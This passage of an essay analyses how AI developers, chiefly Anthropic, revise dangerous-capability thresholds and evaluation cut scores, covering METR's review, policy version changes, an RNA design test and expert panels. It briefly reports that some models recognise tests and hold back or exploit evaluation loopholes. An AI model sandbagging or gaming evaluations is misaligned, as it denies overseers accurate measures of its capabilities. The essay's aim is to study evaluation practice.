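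The report also contained a counting error, because one of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but the accurate result was fifteen people below 50 per cent and one missing answer. METR (2026) lists this as a significant issue in its original review, the version it asks readers to use. It dropped the point from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

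METR was more concerned about the answer options. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 45 per cent would have produced the same result as fifteen who each put it at 1 per cent, though a developer should respond very differently to the two cases. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey's framing may also have influenced staff's answers. Its title named the safety level, and its opening line described their answers as a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the framing and the small number of participants as minor issues. It was more concerned that staff may misjudge how much AI helps them, which its own trials with software developers had led it to suspect. The estimates in the Opus 4.6 system card suggest the same.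 They put the productivity gain from using the model at anywhere from 30 to 700 per cent, according to *The Memo* (2026), a newsletter that quotes the card.

### Right for reasons that came later

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but it would probably have rejected that conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because it had tested the model itself and because, in months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of science.

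This is close to an outside criterion, since neither kind of evidence depends on what the 16 staff said. But the months of public use came after the release, so they could not have supported the decision to release the model. The outcome also doesn't show that the survey works, because a survey that cleared every model would have been right about this one too, and would be wrong only when a model was dangerous.

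METR also disputed how much even a sound survey could establish. It argued that models might take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research, which would fall short of full automation but could speed up AI progress enormously. It also noted that Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development, without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought it probably would be, but wanted to see the argument.

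The review was limited because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not block the review or remove anything from it, and it let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way. It also gave METR useful unpublished material, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

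### What counts as doubling the pace of research

By the time METR's review came out, Anthropic had stopped using an entry-level researcher as the standard. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, sets a threshold that is much harder to meet: a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or to dramatically accelerate AI progress. However, Anthropic considers a different threshold, for models that could sabotage important work, closer in spirit to the old one. It judges that several of its models have crossed that threshold, so the revision did not simply loosen the policy.

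The new standard in version 3.0 was compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers, and on 2 April version 3.1 specified the rate at which AI improves. Under the productivity reading, Opus 4.6 might already have been at the threshold, because *The Memo* reports that the median estimate of its productivity gain was 100 per cent, which is a doubling.

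Five days later, Anthropic relied on the same distinction between productivity and progress in its verdict on Mythos Preview. The distinction is sound because progress also depends on computing power, and each extra hour of research tends to yield less than the one before. Anthropic therefore expects that productivity would have to far more than double before progress doubled. The policy shows how demanding the standard is. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, AI advances by a factor of 9, so two years' progress in one year means a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Self-reported productivity is also too unreliable to base a threshold on.

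Anthropic's two accounts of the change don't quite match. In the log on its website, Anthropic says that neither of the main updates in version 3.1 significantly changed the substance of the policy. In the changelog inside the policy, Anthropic also denies any significant change, but then says that the new definition "involves some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent.

Version 3.4 changed the definition again on 8 July. Under version 3.1, Anthropic compared the rate of progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI. Under version 3.4, the rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Suppose the fastest earlier rate was 10 units a year, progress without AI would now have slowed to 5, and AI brings it back to 10. That is double the rate without AI, so it meets the condition in version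 3.1, but version 3.4 requires 20 units a year.

Anthropic reasons that progress may well continue at its old pace if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. In the same revision, it replaced "could lead to even greater acceleration" with "seems likely to lead". Both edits make the threshold harder to cross. One argument against them is that the slowdown might end. If new chips doubled the rate again, progress would jump to 20, and the developer would have had no warning while AI was doing half the work.

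No laboratory trial could decide between these definitions, because the choice depends on which situation the threshold should warn about. Anthropic cited no model's results and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But a threshold that is harder to cross postpones one of the company's obligations. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must then commission an outside review of any risk report about that model that has important parts redacted.

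The next risk report appeared on 14 August. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, partly because models had saturated its best tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company in effect concedes several of his objections without changing its conclusions. Readers could judge this better if the company also gave its verdict under the April definition. Version 3.4 was still the current policy in mid-November.

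### New measures for an RNA test

Anthropic handled a change to one of its biology tests more carefully. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies, supplies the test. A model gets a small set of RNA sequences with measurements of how well each performs an unnamed function. It has to predict how well other sequences will perform and design better ones. Dyno has given the same task to 57 skilled people since 2018. It has never published the sequences, so models can't have learned the answers in training.

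The prediction score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts all the test sequences in the right order and about 0 if it is guessing. The design score is the performance of the best sequence the model proposes. In April, Anthropic set two benchmarks for each score: doing better on average than three-quarters of the people, and doing better than the best of them.

Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview at prediction on the test. This was awkward because Anthropic had judged Opus 4.8 no more capable than Mythos Preview, so it had run only automated biology tests on it, with no expert panel or trial with human participants. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 then introduced two more measures.

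| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 | Yes |
| Design, best sequence | 10.06 | 11.22 | Yes |
| Prediction, top 5% of sequences | −0.029 | 0.214 | No |
| Design, median sequence | 6.84 | 8.98 | No |

Anthropic's reason for the new prediction measure is that anyone designing a real molecule would make only the most promising candidates, so a model's ability to rank the poor ones matters little. That would be a good reason whichever model had scored best. The company also kept the benchmarks on the old measures, for consistency with earlier cards, and recorded that Opus 4.8 had passed the first benchmark for prediction, so readers can see how the model did under the old rule and what the new measures add. Nobody could have set a human benchmark on the new measures, because the 57 people's results were not available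 in that form.

But the new measure did affect the reasoning, because Anthropic used it to explain why Opus 4.8's better predictions did not make it more dangerous than Mythos Preview, and the verdict on Opus 4.8 depended on that comparison. Correlations also shrink when only the top sequences are left, because those sequences differ less from one another. If the scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.79 over all sequences would fall to about 0.43 among the top 5 per cent. The correlation for Opus 4.8 was roughly zero, which the narrower range alone doesn't explain, so the model does seem to have been bad at picking out the best candidates.

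The verdict would also have been the same without the new measure, because Opus 4.8 did worse than Mythos Preview on seven of nine general life science tests and on every version of a second Dyno task, which involved the protein shells of viruses.

Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on one other test, which measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes that the grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and says that it doesn't rely on this test for its thresholds. Anthropic may well be right, but its staff examined the two results that made the new model look more dangerous and found a reason to discount both. If they didn't look equally hard at the tests on which Mythos Preview did better, they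 may have missed faults that lowered Opus 4.8's scores.

### Verdicts that rest on a few experts

Opus 4.8 had no panel of its own, so its verdict is only as reliable as the one on Mythos Preview. Relying on earlier verdicts in this way can repeat one mistake across several models. Later in 2026, Anthropic held new panels for a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and concluded that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons either. Given the public evidence, that verdict is likely to be right, but it depends heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons.

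The size of a panel can change how strict a cut score is. The rule for Mythos Preview required a 4 from at least a third of the experts and from at least three of them. Suppose that a model is as good as a world-leading specialist, and that each expert independently has an even chance of recognising this and giving it a 4. A panel of nine would meet the rule 91 per cent of the time. If the rule were applied to three chemists alone, all three would have to give a 4, which would happen only 12.5 per cent of the time, and two chemists could never meet it. A developer with so few experts in a field could treat a single 4 as a reason to recruit more.

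The automated tests provide limited backup. In May, Anthropic wrote that it was developing new tests for novel weapons and planned to present them in future, but it had presented none by the time of the verdict on Mythos 5.1. The RNA test still limited the model to a million tokens, which cost about $50. People get two to three hours, which would cost $300 to $750 for a specialist paid $150 to $250 an hour. A larger budget might have raised the model's score, and Anthropic could find out cheaply by running the test at several budgets.

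Anthropic gave outside organisations a version of Mythos 5.1 to test for risks such as the model acting autonomously, but disclosed no similar outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders could contribute most here, because the verdict depends on expert opinion. They could read the experts' ratings and comments in full and check whether the published summary is fair, as METR did when it found the missing answer in the staff survey. This would not necessarily require them to handle dangerous material.

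### How much other developers leave to deliberation

All these cases come from Anthropic, partly because it publishes long system cards and marked-up copies of its policy. They don't show that other developers revise their thresholds less. Some developers have less need to edit their published wording. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can decide that a model above an indicative threshold still doesn't give "meaningful" help. It can also use that discretion to be cautious, as it did with Astra. Google's experts have similar discretion when a model triggers an alert. Amazon's numerical criteria left less room for judgment, at least until the company reinterpreted one of them.

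Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was more binding than its later ones and relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced those tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Even so, Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched capability levels with required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow those recommendations on its own.

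The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the new version as giving up hard commitments in favour of arguments that seem reasonable to the company. It also praises Anthropic for saying so openly, which it considers far better than quietly changing the policy just before a release. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version by someone at the company, replies that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said so, although readers could easily think it had bound itself.

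A developer has less reason to move a threshold if crossing it triggers little automatically, but the outcome then depends more on whoever judges the arguments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the risk reports and also propose changes to the policy. The officer also decides how to interpret it. The board has to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. The Trust can request an outside review of the conclusions but had not done so for the August report, and Mowshowitz urged it to do so next time.

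## When repeated revision fails, and how the failure shows

If a cut score rises along with models' scores, no model may ever cross it, even when the developer logs every revision and gives a plausible reason for each. Each revision may be small and sensible, so the problem shows only over several rounds.

### A cut score that follows the scores

Some simple arithmetic, offered purely as an illustration, shows how this works. Suppose each new model scores *g* points more than the last. Before each verdict, the panel looks at the new score and feels that a truly dangerous model would do *m* points better. It doesn't go straight to that figure, but moves the cut score a fraction *w* of the way there. If the cut score was *d* points above the previous model, then

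new gap = (1 − *w*)(*d* − *g*) + *wm*,

because the new model closes the old gap by *g* points and the panel then moves the gap a fraction *w* of the way towards *m*. Over many rounds the gap settles at

*m* − *g*(1 − *w*)/*w*.

With *m* = 10, *g* = 5 and *w* = 0.5, a gap that starts at 10 falls to 7.5, then 6.25, and keeps shrinking towards 5. No model ever crosses the cut score, however capable it is. The same is true for any *w* above *g*/(*m* + *g*), which here is one third. A panel that moved the cut score only a quarter of the way each time (*w* = 0.25) would flag the fourth new model.

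Applying each new cut score only from the next model onward, as an orderly procedure requires, does less to prevent the failure than requiring outside evidence. With this delay, the gap at the time of the verdict settles at *m* − *g*/*w*, so every model escapes once the panel moves the cut score at least half of the way, instead of just over a third.

Suppose a laboratory trial supports a cut score of 60. Each round, after the panel revises the cut score, the developer moves it a fifth of the way back towards 60.

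| New model | Score | Cut score moved by the panel alone | Cut score also pulled towards 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 55 | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| 2 | 60 | 66.3 | 64.8 |
| 3 | 65 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 70 | 75.3 | 71.2 |
| 5 | 75 | 80.2 | 74.5 |

In the last column, the cut score ends up rising by about 3.3 points a round while the models' scores rise by 5, so the fifth model eventually crosses it. The third would have crossed if the cut score had stayed at 60, so even with the outside value the developer is two models late. A weaker pull towards the outside value may not help. If the developer moves the cut score only a twentieth of the way back to that value each round, the models reach the maximum score of 100 before they catch up with the cut score.

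Barlas and Yasarcan simulated a similar process of sinking goals in *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, giving a workforce an official target and a private one. When the private target followed past performance alone, it collapsed, and performance stalled far below the official target. When the private target depended half on the official one, it dipped and then recovered. They call this second version unrealistic because it guarantees recovery given enough time. The same objection applies to the last column of the table, since someone may misuse the third or fourth model before the fifth crosses the threshold.

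### Comparing each model with the last

Developers come close to this pattern when they judge a new model against models that are already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that by October 2025 the safety frameworks of at least six developers referred to competitors' models in this way. OpenAI's, for example, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another company released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI stayed more protective than the other company. These provisions mostly loosen safeguards rather than change cut scores, but the standard still shifts with the models that are available.

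It is reasonable to judge a new model by how much risk it adds to that of existing models, because a model that only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere adds little, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. But small increases compound. If each model may add 10 per cent to the risk that existing models pose, ten models in a row can multiply the risk by about 2.6. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth, especially with models whose weights are public, because nobody can withdraw them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that people may gradually come to treat an intolerable risk as normal.

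European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones. Their rule, cited by Ziosi and colleagues, is that a new system must bring no more risk than the current state of the art. That standard stays the same or tightens as the technology gets safer, whereas a standard based on the most dangerous model on the market loosens as models become more dangerous. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers to state whether they compare a model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models now available, and finds that they are inconsistent about it. Anthropic's reworded weapons threshold, which uses the AI models of 2023 for comparison, at least keeps the point of comparison fixed.

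### When nothing can contradict the panel

Without an outside criterion, the developer has no 60 to go back to. It can still compare its test with the panel's opinion, but both may be wrong about the same models. The US FDA's statistical guidance for medical tests includes an invented example in which a new test and an older, imperfect one agree about 211 of 220 patients, but both are wrong about seven of those 211. Comparing the two tests could not identify those seven patients. Judging a new test by its agreement with the old one can even count against an improvement, because a test that corrects the old one's errors will disagree with it more often.

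An outsider can recognise this condition from a developer's revision log that cites scores and expert opinions round after round but never a finding that went against the panel. The panel may have been right every time, or none of the evidence collected could have proved it wrong. Laboratory trials take so long that a developer can easily go through several rounds like this without meaning to.

The choice of cases can hide errors too. The FDA warns against testing a device only on very healthy and very ill people, because the results will overstate its accuracy on the patients in between. A developer might likewise validate a cut score of 60 with one model that scored 20 and another that scored 95. Both models would be classified correctly, but a cut score of 40 or 80 would classify them the same way.

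Severe harms from AI may be too rare for experience to correct a bad standard, as it eventually does in many fields. Suppose that a cut score set too high raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, the two figures that experts gave in the forecasting study described earlier. The chance of ten years without an attack would be 97 per cent if the cut score were right and 86 per cent if it were too high. The likelihood ratio is only 1.13, so a panel that was 50 per cent sure its cut score was right would be only 53 per cent sure after ten years without an attack.

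Smaller incidents are more common, but Ziosi and colleagues note that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract attention over those that are most likely or most severe. The failure shows when a developer cites the absence of disasters as support for its threshold. That absence could be good evidence about frequent harms, such as routine fraud, but it provides almost no evidence about a rare one, such as an epidemic.

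The rarity of catastrophes also pushes developers towards comparisons with other models. Williams and colleagues observe that a model's total risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, while differences in risk are easier to assess. So a developer may adopt a moving standard because that is the only standard it can measure.

### Experts who make the same mistakes

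Adding experts to a panel reduces error only as far as their errors differ. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, because they have read the same reports or work for the same company, then averaging sixteen of them is worth

16 / (1 + 15 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9

independent experts. A panel of a hundred would be worth 2.0. The experts may be perfectly sincere, and the small spread in their answers will look like confidence. Exam judges who copied the same figures converged in this way.

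An employer or sponsor can also give experts a common interest in one answer. Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, studied medical panels that had recently revised the definitions of common diseases. In the 14 panels that disclosed their members' interests, an average of 75 per cent of members had financial ties to drug or device companies, and people with such ties chaired 12 of the panels. No panel rigorously assessed the harm that a wider definition might do. The study shows that a whole field can rely on panels whose members share an interest, but it can't show that the ties influenced the decisions, because only one panel declared no relevant ties, which left little to compare the others with.

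Experts on a panel have trouble seeing errors they all share. The signs visible to outsiders are that the experts all give the same reasons or cite the same few documents, and that a second panel with different members and sources reaches a clearly different answer.

Organisers can produce agreement even among independent experts by questioning only those who give unwelcome answers. In medicine this is called discrepant resolution. Researchers compare a new test with an old one and use a third to decide which was right when the two disagree. In the FDA's example, rechecking the nine disagreements raises the apparent agreement from 95.9 to 99.5 per cent. This overstates the new test's accuracy, which is only 96.4 per cent, because the seven cases in which both tests were wrong are never rechecked.

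Agreement can only rise under this procedure, whatever the third test is. The FDA notes that even a coin flip would raise it. On average, the coin would settle four or five of the nine disagreements in the new test's favour, lifting agreement to about 98 per cent. The remedy is to recheck some of the agreeing cases as well, as Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) recommend. Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey had the same flaw. The flaw shows when a report's count of worrying answers falls after a follow-up, and the report doesn't mention any follow-up with the people who gave reassuring answers.

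### Tests that no longer fit the models

When a test is saturated, revising its cut score does little. A panel that always sets the cut score ten points above the latest model's score would have to set it at 108 out of 100 once a model scores 98. Even below the ceiling, differences between models may be too small to mean anything. If the best model scores 98 on a test of 100 questions and the fifth-best scores 95, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.8 points and the same gap would be convincing.

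*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the source of the earlier count of saturated tests, found that larger tests were indeed less saturated. But when the study gave test size its full weight in the calculation, only 18 per cent of the tests stayed in the same saturation band, although their ranking remained similar. An outsider can therefore rely more on a comparison between two tests than on a label such as "highly saturated". There are stronger signs of failure if the developer treats the order of the top models as meaningful when their scores lie within the margin of error, or if in each round it cites the test less and the experts' impressions more in its verdicts.

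Akhtar and colleagues also point out that models' scores can cluster well below the ceiling, which they call stagnation. A new kind of model, such as one that reasons at length or uses tools, may then score much higher and make the test informative again. A developer that had seen five models score around 50 might expect to have years before any model reached a cut score of 60, and then see the next model score 80.

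The same score can also indicate a different level of danger when the kind of model changes. The developer learned what a 66 means from models that only answered questions. A model that can search the literature, run software and check its own work may score 66 and give a novice far more help. Some of the newest models also make the test less reliable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that holds back when it recognises a test will score too low, and one that exploits a loophole will score too high.

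Repeated revision shows signs of failing when results that used to rise and fall together no longer do. A model might do much better than its predecessors at guiding people through whole procedures but no better on questions about the separate steps. Or its score might change when evaluators disguise the test as ordinary work. Either finding is a reason to run a new trial before reusing the old cut score.

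### When the test redefines the capability

In all these cases the capability stays the same while the developer measures it badly. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) describes a deeper failure, in which the test changes what people mean by the capability. Researchers first assume that success on a test shows a broader ability. They then build systems to succeed on the test, and in time the field comes to understand the ability as whatever those systems do.

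This differs from Goodhart's law, which says roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Under Goodhart's law, the measure drifts away from a fixed target. In the loop Kalaitzidis describes, the target drifts too, so nobody sees a growing gap between them. In the running example, "can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure" would slowly come to mean "does well on 100 questions about procedures that have gone wrong". The experts could then sincerely agree that a model with a low score lacks the capability.

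Kalaitzidis proposes an audit in four steps, which a panel could apply to that threshold as follows.

1. State the capability. The model can guide a novice through the procedure.
2. Spell out what this assumes. Novices make mistakes that they don't notice and can't describe properly.
3. Work out what the model must therefore be able to do. It has to recognise a problem from an incomplete or misleading account, and ask for what is missing.
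4. Ask whether the test can tell such a model from one with a simpler skill. Written questions that supply every relevant fact can't, because a model that merely remembers textbooks could answer them.

A better test would leave out a crucial fact and record whether the model asked for it.

Kalaitzidis examines a different case, a proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn on their own as people do. They suggest comparing how many attempts a system and a person need to learn a new task, and how many hours of speech a system and a child need to learn a language. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could match the human figures by fitting statistical patterns, without the continuous feedback from its surroundings that the proposal's own sources describe as essential to learning. Kalaitzidis suggests cutting off that feedback and testing whether the system still learns.

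The paper offers an argument and one worked case, but no data on how often the loop occurs. Kalaitzidis accepts that the method should be rejected if ordinary tests predict behaviour in truly new conditions as well as the audited ones do. The method is also hard to apply to danger. Kalaitzidis wants a test to detect the right inner mechanism, but a novice who gets a working procedure from a model is equally dangerous whether the model understood the chemistry or matched patterns. For a capability threshold, it is more useful to ask whether a harmless model could pass the test and whether a dangerous one could fail it.

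If the revisions became circular, the definition of the capability in a developer's documents would move closer to the wording of the test. Anthropic's reworded weapons threshold does resemble the top grade on its experts' rating scale, but that alone is weak evidence of circularity, since an older version of the policy set a similar standard. It would be stronger evidence if nobody on the panel could describe a dangerous model that the test would miss.

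### What an outsider can check

Outsiders rarely see a panel's discussions, but three checks need little more than a record of scores, cut scores and revisions.

The easiest check is to count how many revisions go in each direction. If a panel's mistakes were equally likely to go either way, five loosening revisions in a row would happen one time in 32. Of the medical publications that Moynihan and colleagues examined, ten widened the definition of a disease, one narrowed it, and five were unclear. If widening and narrowing were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided in favour of widening would happen about six times in a thousand.

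A record of revisions in one direction still needn't mean bias. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* acknowledges that lower diagnostic thresholds often improve health, for example when people with high blood pressure learn of it early. Similarly, if all of an AI developer's first tests were too easy, it would have good reason to raise every cut score. A real problem may also not show up in the count, because a developer can offset one large loosening with several trivial tightenings, or leave every number unchanged while its panel reads the threshold more strictly. The size of each revision and the evidence for it are therefore worth recording.

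The outsider can also plot the gap between the cut score and the best model's score. If the cut score is fixed, the gap shrinks by as much as the best model's score rises. In the earlier table, where the panel alone moves the cut score, the gap settles near 5 while the models improve by 25 points. By the last round, the cut score rises 4.8 points for every 5 the models gain. A developer that reported each verdict separately could truthfully say every time that its model was several points below the cut score.

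This check works only if the developer publishes scores and cut scores on comparable versions of a test, because new questions alone can move both numbers. If progress is uneven, the gap will jump around even when the cut score is following the scores, so it helps to check how far the cut score moves after each large jump. A slowly shrinking gap can also be misleading, as the example with a weak outside pull showed.

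The hardest check is to ask whether the opposite result would have led to the opposite revision. If a panel raised its cut score because a model scored 66 and its answers looked like textbook material, would it have lowered the cut score for a model that scored 54 and gave unexpectedly expert answers? The panel can also use this question to check its own reasoning. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people assess new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair as possible.

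An outsider with access to the reviewers can go further and show some of them a reversed result. Murray and colleagues tried something similar when they asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given. A random guess at which three were false would have a 1 in 220 chance of being right. A developer could send half its reviewers the real case for a revision and the other half a version with the score and conclusion reversed, and tell them all about the test afterwards. If both halves approved, their approval would not be evidence for the revision.

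Some asymmetry is reasonable, since a cautious developer may demand more evidence for loosening a threshold than for tightening it. A panel can also pass this check while making the mistake that the arithmetic describes. If a cut score simply follows the latest score, it will fall after a low result as readily as it rises after a high one, so its revisions will go both ways whenever scores fluctuate enough, and only the gap will reveal the mistake.

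None of the checks can replace judging the reasons for a change. The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* describes this difficulty in ordinary organisations, where lowering a goal is sometimes wise, but people under pressure also persuade themselves that they will return to the old standard once things settle down. If a developer makes such a promise, an outsider can at least ask when the old cut score will return and what evidence would prevent that.
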